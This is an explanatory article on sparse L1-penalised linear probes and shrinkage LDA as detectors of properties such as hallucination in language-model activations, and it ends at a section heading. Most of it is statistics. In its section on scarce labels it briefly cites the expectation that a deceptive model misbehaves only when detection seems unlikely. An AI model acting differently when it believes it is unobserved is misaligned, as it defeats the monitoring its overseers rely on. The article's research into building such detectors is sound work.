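# Sparse L1-penalised linear probes on model activations: can a few labelled examples yield an interpretable detector?

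## What is a sparse linear probe, and what would make it interpretable?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal numbers of a neural network, usually a language model, to detect some property of the text the network is processing, such as verb tense or deception. In a sparse linear probe, most of the weights are exactly zero, so the output depends on only a few features, and a person can look at each one. A detector with eight inputs should be easier to check than one with thousands, but this is less obvious when it was built from only a few dozen labelled examples.

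Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position the model computes a list of numbers, the activation vector. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of a family of open-weight models, gives a length of 4,096 for the version with 8 billion parameters, which has 32 layers. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

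s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

A high score means that the property is probably present. Most probes are logistic regressions, which also turn the score into a probability.

A weighted sum seems to detect hallucination (a false statement that the model presents as fact) nearly as well as a more complex classifier. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on the same activations, over 12 pairings of model and dataset. The two never differ by more than 0.01 in AUROC, a detection score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

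For example, a researcher might collect 50 answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, check each by hand, and find that 25 contain a hallucination. For each answer, she keeps one activation vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector could come from the last token, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), since by then the model has processed everything before it, or it could be an average over the answer's tokens, as in *Grounding Probes* (2026). The number of labelled examples, n, is then 50, and the number of features, d, is 4,096. The few-label regime is the case in which n is much smaller than d.

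### Few labels, many features

Labels are scarce mainly because the behaviours people most want to detect are rare or hidden. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, expect future models to produce plenty of ordinary behaviour and very little misbehaviour, either because training has worked or because a deceptive model misbehaves only when detection seems unlikely. They trained probes on as few as 1 to 10 positive examples and tuned them without the usual validation set, because someone with so few positives could not spare any for it. Negative examples are plentiful, and using more of them can help. With 1 to 10 positives, training a spam detector on 1,750 negatives, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. The even split in the running example is therefore a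 simplification.

Hallucinations are common enough, but labelling them cleanly takes work. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a real version of the running example. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Collecting 1,000 questions of each kind took at least 20,000 generated answers, not counting those to the discarded questions.

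Features, by contrast, take almost no effort to collect. One pass of the model over an answer yields 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers, along with many other values.

Suppose we want the probe to give each of the 50 answers a particular score, say +1 for a hallucination and −1 otherwise. That gives 50 equations in 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the constant). Unless the activation vectors are linearly dependent, the exact solutions form a 4,047-dimensional family. A perfect fit exists even if we assign the labels by coin toss. If a vector v is at right angles to all 50 activation vectors, adding it to the weights changes no training score, but it shifts the score of a new answer with activation vector x by v·x, which is usually not zero. We therefore can't use the training scores to choose between these probes.

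*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports one such case, where probes predict whether a prompt calls for a tool. A probe with 94,720 inputs, trained on 900 prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.9998 on its training data but 0.880 on new prompts. A sparse probe with non-zero weights on 151 inputs reached 0.934 on the same test. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity, and may overstate its benefit somewhat, because the two probes also used different internal quantities.

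The labels alone don't determine which fit to use, so training usually adds a penalty on the weights. An L2 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The resulting probe is normally dense, meaning that nearly every feature keeps some weight. An L1 penalty adds a term proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The features that keep a non-zero weight are the probe's support. *Grounding Probes* instead restricts the weight vector to combinations of the k directions along which the activations vary most, which cuts the free parameters from d + 1 to k + 1. This guards against overfitting but doesn't produce a short list of features to read, since each of those directions generally mixes all the coordinates.

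The number of neurons with nonzero weights in a sparse probe depends on both the model and the strength of the penalty the researcher sets. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucination, treats this number as an estimate of how many neurons the task needs, but the estimate is relative to the chosen penalty.

### Neurons, coordinates and latents

A short list is only as informative as the things on it, and probes use three kinds of feature.

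The 4,096 numbers in the running example are coordinates of the residual stream, a running total passed from layer to layer. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

Each layer has a feed-forward block, which expands the stream into a longer list of numbers (14,336 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down to 4,096. A neuron is one entry of the longer list, measured after the nonlinear function. This Llama model has 458,752 neurons across its 32 layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which brought the term "sparse probing" to language models, reserves the word "neuron" for these entries. Other papers use the word more loosely. For example, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls any coordinate a neuron.

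SAE latents come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The encoder computes f(x) = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector as W_dec·f(x) + b_dec. Each entry of f(x) is one latent. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, which is 8 or 32 times the width of the residual stream.

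Two ideas explain why it matters which kind a probe uses. The first is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. When each concept is active only rarely, a network can give the concepts directions that are almost at right angles, with only a little interference between them. Suppose there are m concepts, of which at most k are active at once, and concept j has direction a_j and strength z_j. A probe for concept i with weights b_i outputs the sum of z_j(b_i·a_j) over all active concepts, so every other active concept interferes unless b_i·a_j is zero. Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to keep all this interference small, and that nearly as many are necessary. Since m appears only inside the logarithm, the number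 of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their proof also shows that b_i has to be nearly at right angles to the other concepts' directions but need not point along a_i, so a good detector's weights do not necessarily show how the model represents the concept.

The second idea is the privileged basis. A basis is a choice of axes, and it is privileged when something in the network makes those axes special. The nonlinearity does this for neurons because it acts on each entry separately. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its axes at random, apply the reverse rotation to the matrices that take input from it, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates.

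There is some evidence that the neuron axes matter in practice. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best single neurons predicted compound words such as "social security" better than random mixtures of neurons did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that reproduces how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, which is computed one step later.

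A zero weight therefore means something different in each case. On a neuron, it means that the detector ignores a unit that might have represented a concept. Superposition limits what we can conclude from this. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons that all respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron is a clean detector, but their sum separates the phrase from the alternatives almost perfectly. If a probe zeroed two of the three, its list of remaining neurons would be misleading about which ones respond to the phrase.

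Which weights are zero in a probe on the residual stream depends largely on the choice of axes. A weight vector of length 1 has the same L2 penalty whether it lies along a single axis or is spread evenly over all 4,096, but its L1 penalty is 1 in the first case and 64 in the second (4,096 entries of 1/64 each). An L1 penalty therefore strongly favours directions that line up with the axes, and there is no architectural reason for concepts in the residual stream to do so.

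In real models, a few coordinates do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with abnormally large values. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later experiment on a much smaller model, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the unusual coordinates did not appear when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. The large values therefore look like a side effect of training and give little reason to read a coordinate as a concept. Coordinates with the same number also don't correspond across models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine independently trained copies of a 70-million-parameter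 model and found that their residual streams differed by what was statistically a random rotation. Nobody has yet repeated this on very large models.

A zero weight on an SAE latent means that the detector doesn't use that dictionary entry, which is closer to what people want to know. But the encoder computes every latent from the whole activation vector, so a probe that uses a single latent is sparse in the dictionary but still depends on thousands of activation coordinates. Most latents are also off most of the time. In one autoencoder that Tyagi and Heimersheim used, about 408 of 16,384 were active at once. A latent that stays off in all 50 training answers gets a zero weight, however relevant it is.

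### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A test set with 25 hallucinated and 25 sound answers has 625 such pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the hallucinated answer scores higher. It requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes.

A detector in use needs a threshold, and precision, recall and F1 measure how well it performs at that threshold. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and the detector flags 150 answers, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 0.53, recall 0.80 and F1 0.64. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers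 were hallucinated and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 8 and raise about 77 false alarms. Precision would fall to about 0.09, while AUROC would stay the same. A detector for a rare behaviour can therefore have a good AUROC but raise too many false alarms to be useful. This is why Tyagi and Heimersheim also report recall at a threshold that flags only 1% of the negatives.

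None of these numbers bears on whether anyone understands the detector. For that it has to pass five tests, of which accuracy is only the first:

1. It is accurate on examples that played no part in its training.
2. Its support is small enough for a person to go through.
3. A person can describe what each feature in the support responds to.
4. The same features return when someone retrains the probe on a new sample.
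5. The descriptions predict what the detector will do on new text, including text unlike the training data (a distribution shift).

A probe can pass some of these and fail others. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) fitted L1 probes to all 348,160 neurons of Google's Gemma 3 4B. The probe for biomedical questions kept eight neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.974, while the one for open-ended web questions kept four and reached 0.628. They refitted each probe on five random resamples of its training data and measured the overlap between the resulting lists as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct ones. Two lists of eight with six neurons in common would score 0.6. The average overlap was 0.69 for the biomedical probe and 0.45 for the other. Both probes started from 2,000 questions, so a probe trained on 50 answers would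 probably do worse.

The third and fifth tests are the easiest to confuse. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. But paper titles made up less than half of everything that activated it, and the rest were section titles, so "paper titles" would have been a natural but incomplete description.

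## What goes wrong when dimensions outnumber labels, and what does covariance shrinkage repair?

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to a 1936 paper by Ronald Fisher, builds a linear probe from averages and covariances. Its formula requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible with 50 labelled answers and 4,096 features. The standard repair is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one. How much this helps depends heavily on the data, and the resulting detector uses every feature.

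### From two Gaussians to a weighted sum

LDA assumes that the activation vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The classes have different means, μ₁ for positive examples and μ₀ for negative ones, but the same covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature within a class, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of features. Up to a constant that is the same for both classes, the log-density of an activation vector x in class c is

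−½(x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

To get the log-odds, we subtract the expression for class 0 from the one for class 1. Each contains the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and since both classes have the same Σ, these terms cancel. Everything left is linear in x. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, write the result as

log-odds = wᵀx + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

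b = −½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀)

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of positive and negative examples. The constant b only moves the threshold, so it has no effect on AUROC. If the Gaussian assumption holds, no other score has a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out.

The mean-difference direction, μ₁ − μ₀, is a usable probe by itself. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ lowers the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. It also lets the probe use one feature to cancel noise in another.

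Suppose there are two features, each with a within-class variance of 1, and the correlation between them within each class is 0.8. The first is higher by 1 on average in hallucinated answers. The second has the same average in both classes, so it is useless alone. The mean-difference probe scores an answer by the first feature and reaches an AUROC of 0.76. The LDA weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second feature removes much of the noise the two share, which cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.36 without changing the gap between the classes and raises the AUROC to 0.88.

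The two probes coincide when the within-class covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds that the probes stay close when the variances in different directions don't differ too much. If the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the cosine between the two weight vectors is at least 2√κ/(κ + 1), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This lower bound is 0.8 for κ = 4 and about 0.2 for κ = 100.

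### Why the sample covariance has no inverse

Nobody knows the true Σ, so we have to estimate it. We subtract from each training vector the average of its own class, multiply each resulting deviation by its own transpose, and add up the products:

S = (1/(n − 2)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ̂_c(i))(xᵢ − μ̂_c(i))ᵀ

Here μ̂_c(i) is the sample mean of example i's class. In the running example, S has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries, and we would estimate them from 50 vectors that hold about 205,000 numbers in all.

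The deviations of the 25 hallucinated answers sum to zero, so at most 24 of them are linearly independent, and the same goes for the 25 sound answers. S therefore has rank at most 48. It has zero variance in the other 4,048 dimensions, so inverting it would mean dividing by zero.

The activations do vary in those dimensions, but 50 examples are too few to show it. Along any direction at right angles to all the deviations, the 25 hallucinated training answers share a single value, and the 25 sound ones also share a single value. If the two values differ, the direction separates the training set perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker show that LDA converges to such a direction if we add a small positive number to the diagonal of S, so that it can be inverted, and then let that number go to zero. The weights approach the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the deviations, rather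 than the direction given by Fisher's theory. A perfect fit of this kind is possible even with random labels.

One alternative is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix where it can and discards the remaining directions. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) examines seven related discriminant methods when every class has the same number of examples. For three of them, the discarded directions are exactly the ones that hold the information about class differences. The directions that are left have tied or zero eigenvalues, so rounding error determines which are chosen. Changing only the number of processor threads changed the accuracy of these three methods by up to 7, 12 and 57 percentage points. Qu confirmed the underlying algebra on both residual-stream activations and text embeddings.

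### More labels than dimensions is still not enough

The trouble does not end when n passes d. To see why, it helps to describe a covariance matrix by its eigenvalues, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so that every eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance nevertheless spread out, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range they fill when n and d are both large:

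from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

With twice as many examples as dimensions, the eigenvalues range from 0.09 to 2.9. The data then appear to vary about 34 times as much in some directions as in others, even though the true variance is the same in every direction. When n is below d, the same formula gives the range of the nonzero eigenvalues. In the running example, these would lie between roughly 65 and 100 and the rest would be zero, whereas the correct value for every eigenvalue is 1.

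LDA divides by the eigenvalues of the sample covariance, so it puts the most weight on the directions whose variance the sample underestimates most. The estimated mean difference also contains noise along those directions, and the division amplifies that noise.

Bhandari and colleagues used a sample of 20,000 training examples, far more than most people will have, for a model with 3,072 dimensions. At 6.5 examples per dimension, the formula gives a range of 0.37 to 1.94. With the full training set, about 400 examples per dimension, the range narrows to 0.90 to 1.10. The larger set also raised LDA's AUROC on new trivia questions by 0.054 for that model, Llama 3.2 3B, and by 0.033 for Qwen 2.5 3B, which already had 9.8 examples per dimension in the smaller sample. So an LDA probe can be short of data even when it has several times more labels than features.

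### Shrinkage

A shrinkage estimate blends the sample covariance with a simple target that is safe to invert:

S_α = (1 − α)S + αmI

Here I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance (the sum of the diagonal of S divided by d), and α is a number between 0 and 1. The blend keeps the eigenvectors of S and replaces each eigenvalue e with (1 − α)e + αm, which moves it toward m. No eigenvalue can be lower than αm, so the blended matrix has an inverse whenever α is above zero.

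Many papers use S + λI instead and call λ a ridge. Sadeghi and Becker show that this gives the same family of probes. S + λI is a positive multiple of S_α with α = λ/(λ + m), so the two weight vectors differ only by a positive constant, which does not change how they rank examples. A ridge equal to the average variance corresponds to α = ½.

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula for α in 2004 that needs no validation set, which matters when there are few labels to spare. Write xᵢ for the n deviations, and let S be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. The formula compares two quantities:

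δ = (1/d)‖S − mI‖²

β = (1/(dn)) [(1/n) Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖⁴ − ‖S‖²]

α = min(β, δ)/δ

For a matrix, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. δ measures how far the sample covariance is from the target. β uses the spread of the individual matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ around their average to estimate how much of that distance is sampling noise. If nearly all of it is noise, α is close to 1. As n grows, β falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, while δ approaches the distance between the true covariance and the target, so α goes to zero unless the target equals the true covariance.

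If the true covariance in the running example were the identity, α would be about 0.98. The zero eigenvalues would rise to 0.98 and those between 65 and 100 would fall to between about 2 and 3, bringing them all much closer to the true value of 1.

The formula can fail at the smallest sample sizes. Some software, including the widely used scikit-learn library, applies it to each class separately, which fails when a class has only two examples. The two examples deviate from their average by equal and opposite amounts, so xᵢxᵢᵀ is the same matrix for both. β and α are then zero, so no shrinkage is applied, even though it is most needed when examples are so few. To avoid this, Qu pooled the deviations of all classes.

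Ledoit and Wolf chose α to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance estimate, but the best covariance estimate does not necessarily give the best detector. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) notes that a Bayesian argument justifies adding the ridge term λI in linear regression under certain assumptions, but that in classification it is "merely a heuristic" for coping with a badly behaved matrix. *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for the error rate of regularised LDA on Gaussian data with many dimensions, which makes it possible to choose the regularisation that minimises classification errors directly.

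### What full shrinkage leaves

At α = 1 the sample covariance drops out of the formula, so S_α is a multiple of the identity and w is a multiple of μ̂₁ − μ̂₀. Full shrinkage towards a scaled identity therefore gives the mean-difference probe, and values of α between 0 and 1 give probes between LDA and the mean-difference probe.

Another common target is the diagonal of S, which keeps each feature's own variance and sets every covariance to zero. Full shrinkage then gives

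w_j = (μ̂₁j − μ̂₀j)/σ̂_j²

This rule weighs each feature by its own mean difference and variance and ignores all correlations. In the two-feature example, it would give the second feature no weight and miss the improvement from 0.76 to 0.88. Preprocessing can affect which of the two limits applies. If a researcher first rescales every feature to a variance of 1, shrinking towards the identity amounts to shrinking towards the diagonal in the original units.

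How much the correlations matter varies a lot between studies. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. Their diagonal rule reached validation AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.65, against 0.61 to 0.77 for LDA without shrinkage, so most of the weaker probes' shortfall came from ignoring correlations. But in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a detector for harmful prompts built on LDA directions lost only about one F1 point when it used the diagonal (85.2 against 86.3 on Llama 3.1 8B), and 0.5 to 0.8 points when it used the plain mean difference.

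An intermediate amount of shrinkage often works best. Sadeghi and Becker tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They estimated S from fewer examples than dimensions and tried 13 ridge values, from a thousandth of the average variance to a thousand times it. In all six combinations of model and concept, AUROC on held-out text peaked near a ridge equal to the average variance (α = ½), where it was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean-difference end. The best ridge ranged only from about a third of the average variance to three times it, so α = ½ is a reasonable first guess when there are no labels for tuning. However, these probes used far more examples than the 50 in the running example.

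### Evidence from hallucination probes

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared the main options for detecting hallucination on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The models read factual and hallucinated answers from the datasets instead of writing their own. Averaged over the nine model–dataset combinations, AUROC was 0.834 for projection onto the mean difference, 0.920 for LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and 0.952 for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Shrinkage LDA therefore closed about 73% of the gap between the simplest probe and the best one.

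The datasets held between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, well beyond a few labels, but the covariance was still hard to estimate. Five-fold cross-validation left about 3,300 training examples on the smallest dataset, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and about 4,700 on the next. Even the largest had only about four training examples per dimension. Lee and colleagues also tried rescaling by the full inverse square root of the covariance before fitting the logistic regression. AUROC dropped from 0.952 to 0.790, which they attributed to amplified noise in low-variance directions.

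They conclude that a single mean shift dominates the hallucination signal, partly because AUROC falls to 0.499 when they remove the mean-difference direction from the activations. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the direction gives the two classes the same average in every remaining direction and leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to fit. The same happens in the two-feature example, where removing the first feature takes AUROC to 0.5 even though the second feature had contributed 0.12. The comparison between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative and shows that the other directions contribute a good deal. The mean-difference direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the activations, which leaves plenty of other variation for a probe to correct for.

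Shrinkage LDA also did slightly worse than unpenalised logistic regression, which reached 0.928. Lee and colleagues suggest that the activations may not be Gaussian enough for LDA, and statistical tests rejected normality in all nine combinations. Logistic regression assumes less because it models only the log-odds, not the distribution of activations within each class.

In the paper's tests on smaller samples, a method that first compresses the activations to three directions (partial least squares, whose first direction is the mean difference) beat logistic regression on all the features with 200 labels or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more. This fits the general pattern that fewer labels call for a more restricted probe, though the paper does not report how shrinkage LDA did at those sizes.

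Bhandari and colleagues tested the claim that better covariance estimation closes most of the gap to more complex probes, and their results contradicted it. They trained LDA on between 643,000 and 1.22 million examples, or 280 to 600 per dimension. With that much data, the Ledoit–Wolf formula set α between 0.00002 and 0.00008, which is almost no shrinkage, and tuning α on validation data changed the test AUROC by at most 0.010. A small neural network on the same activations still beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the network reached 0.732 and LDA reached 0.632.

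The theory predicts the first half of this result, because little noise is left to remove at that ratio. The second half shows that a linear probe can fall short for reasons unrelated to covariance, but the labelling scheme may exaggerate the shortfall. To stop the probe from exploiting clues such as answer length, Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the word matched the answer's correctness. The label is then positive for a correct answer followed by "True" and for a wrong answer followed by "False", which makes the task an exclusive-or problem. If the activations represented correctness and the appended word only as two separate directions, a neural network could solve the task but no weighted sum of the two could. Bhandari and colleagues say they have not ruled this out. Their result therefore does not contradict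 Lee and colleagues' finding that a neural network gained nothing over logistic regression on ordinary labels.

### Two to ten examples per class

Qu ran the most systematic test with very few labels, on text classification rather than on detectors of model behaviour. The features were text embeddings (vectors that a model produces to represent a whole sentence) from three models. MiniLM and BGE-large are encoders that read text in both directions, and E5-Mistral is a language model that its developers adapted to produce embeddings. Four datasets had between 4 and 150 classes. For each combination, Qu drew 2, 3, 5 or 10 examples per class, repeated each draw ten times, and compared three methods:

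- nearest centroid, which assigns a text to the class with the closest average and is the mean-difference rule when there are two classes
- a logistic-regression probe, with the penalty tuned by cross-validation on the few available examples
- LDA with a pooled Ledoit–Wolf covariance

On E5-Mistral, shrinkage LDA beat the tuned probe in all 16 settings, by 3.1 percentage points on average, and beat nearest centroid in all 16, by 7.1 points. On BGE-large it was below nearest centroid in all 16. The accuracies on a set of banking questions with 77 classes and five examples per class show the reversal:

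| Embedding model | Dimensions | Nearest centroid | Tuned probe | Shrinkage LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.768 | 0.797 | 0.771 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.821 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.602 | 0.720 | 0.760 |
| E5-Mistral, compressed | 1,024 | 0.633 | 0.719 | 0.754 |

The last row shows that compressing the E5-Mistral embeddings to 1,024 dimensions, the same number as BGE-large, barely changed the results, so the number of dimensions does not explain why shrinkage LDA did well on E5-Mistral. Qu suggests that ordinary distances between E5-Mistral embeddings reflect meaning poorly, and that correcting for the within-class covariance fixes much of this. On BGE-large the class averages were already good enough, and the covariance estimate seems to have added more noise than information. Qu did not measure the geometry directly, and E5-Mistral was the only embedding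 model in the study built from the kind of language model that probes usually target.

Qu therefore suggests trying a covariance correction if nearest centroid does much worse than a tuned probe in a pilot run, but has not tested this rule.

These results are hard to carry over to a two-class detector because all the classes contribute to one pooled covariance. With five examples per class, 77 classes give 385 vectors and a matrix of rank up to 308, while two classes give 10 vectors and a rank of at most 8. On the dataset closest to the two-class case, a set of news articles with four topics, shrinkage LDA matched or beat nearest centroid in only 4 of 12 settings, all of them on E5-Mistral.

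There is little evidence on two-class activation probes at this scale. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who used 1 to 10 positive examples, chose a simpler rule based on cosine similarity to each class average and left the mean difference and LDA to future work.

Mohammad and Bayazıt come closest. Their detector computes an LDA direction at every layer, projects the prompt's last token onto each one, and passes seven summary statistics of the resulting curve to a very small neural network. With 100 training samples, the detector's F1 was 52.1 using the raw inverse of the covariance, 78.3 using only the diagonal, 79.6 using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and 81.7 using a fixed ridge of 0.01. All three forms of regularisation improved F1 by at least 26 points, and they differed from each other by at most 3.4. Mohammad and Bayazıt credit Ledoit–Wolf with a particular advantage at this sample size, but the ridge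 scored 2.1 points higher, as one might expect given that the formula for α is not designed for classification.

The raw-inverse figure is harder to trust for two reasons. The numbers measure the whole detector, not a single LDA probe. The raw inverse also scored only 61.3 on Llama with the full training set, which apparently contains more than 10,000 prompts and should make the matrix invertible. Bhandari and colleagues got much better results from unshrunk LDA at 6.5 examples per dimension, so some of the collapse may come from another part of the pipeline.

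### The weights stay dense

A probe with a shrunken covariance still gives weight to nearly every feature. To see why, start from the equation that defines its weights, (1 − α)Sw + αmw = μ̂₁ − μ̂₀, and rearrange it:

w = [μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ − (1 − α)Sw]/(αm)

Since S is a sum of products of deviations, Sw is a weighted sum of those deviations, so the whole weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations. In the running example, this sum has 50 vectors of 4,096 entries each, and an entry of the total is zero only if 50 numbers cancel exactly. More shrinkage doesn't help, because full shrinkage gives the mean difference, which is just as dense. SAE latents that are off in every training example do get zero weight, but hundreds or thousands of non-zero weights remain.

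A large weight does not mean that a feature differs between the classes, so reading only the largest weights can mislead. In the two-feature example, the second feature gets a weight of −0.8 although it has no relation to the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared weights with activation patterns over 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe's activation pattern is its weight vector multiplied by the covariance of the activations. For LDA, this pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means, and for these probes the two pointed in nearly the same direction (a median cosine of 0.99). The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen.

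The weights were also less repeatable. The paper trained each probe on five overlapping parts of the data and compared the two least similar versions. Their median cosine was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference. Mohammad and Bayazıt report a cosine above 0.97 between LDA directions from different training splits, but each split used 80% of the data, so any two shared at least three quarters of their examples.

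The mean difference is therefore a better guide to how the classes differ than the LDA weights, even though the weights usually make the better detector. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split when they added directions to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The direction that best detected truthfulness shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

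Keeping only the eight largest LDA weights would give a short list but change the detector. The other 4,088 weights may cancel noise in those eight features, and deleting them would bring that noise back. In the two-feature example, keeping only the larger weight lowers AUROC from 0.88 back to 0.76. A short list that works as a detector has to come from a procedure that chooses the features and fits their weights together.

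## How does an L1 penalty choose a small set of features?

An L1 penalty chooses the features and fits their weights in a single optimisation. It adds a fixed amount to the training loss for every unit of weight, so a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. That improvement depends on the feature's relation to the label, its correlations with other features and its units, so the selected features are not necessarily the ones most related to hallucination.

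### Two objectives

One option is to add the penalty to logistic regression. Set yᵢ to 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a sound one, and let pᵢ be the probe's probability that answer i is hallucinated. L1 logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and λ now sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The constant b carries no penalty. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, describe a fast algorithm for this problem and provide it in a software package called glmnet. They point out that λ can't go all the way to zero when features outnumber examples. Some weight vector then separates the training answers perfectly, and multiplying it by ever larger numbers keeps lowering the loss, so the weights grow without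 limit.

The other option is to add the penalty to LDA. From here on, δ stands for the mean difference μ̂₁ − μ̂₀, not for the distance in the Ledoit–Wolf formula. LDA with a shrunken covariance S_α solves S_αw = δ. This is the same as minimising ½wᵀS_αw − δᵀw, because the gradient of that expression is S_αw − δ. The sparse discriminant minimises

½wᵀS_αw − δᵀw + λ‖w‖₁

For two classes, *Multiclass Sparse Discriminant Analysis* (Mai, Yang and Zou, 2015) uses this objective with the unshrunken covariance. *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (Gaynanova, Booth and Wells, 2013) uses a closely related objective that combines an L1 penalty with a shrunken covariance.

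Shrinkage is useful alongside the L1 penalty because the objective may have no minimum without it. In the running example, the unshrunk sample covariance S has zero variance in 4,048 dimensions. If the weights move from zero along a direction v with zero variance, the quadratic term stays at zero and the objective changes in proportion to λ‖v‖₁ − δᵀv. If δᵀv is larger than λ‖v‖₁, the objective falls without limit. With 50 answers, such a direction almost always exists once λ is small enough. Shrinkage with any α above zero adds a multiple of the squared weights, which eventually outgrows δᵀw, so there is exactly one minimum at every λ.

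Shrinkage alone leaves the probe dense and does not reduce the noise in the estimated mean difference. Each of the 4,096 estimated differences has some error, and a probe that uses all of them accumulates all the errors. Mai, Zou and Yuan (2011), in *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions*, cite a proof that this noise can make such a classifier no better than random guessing in high enough dimensions, even when the covariance is known to be the identity.

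### The optimality conditions and the algorithm

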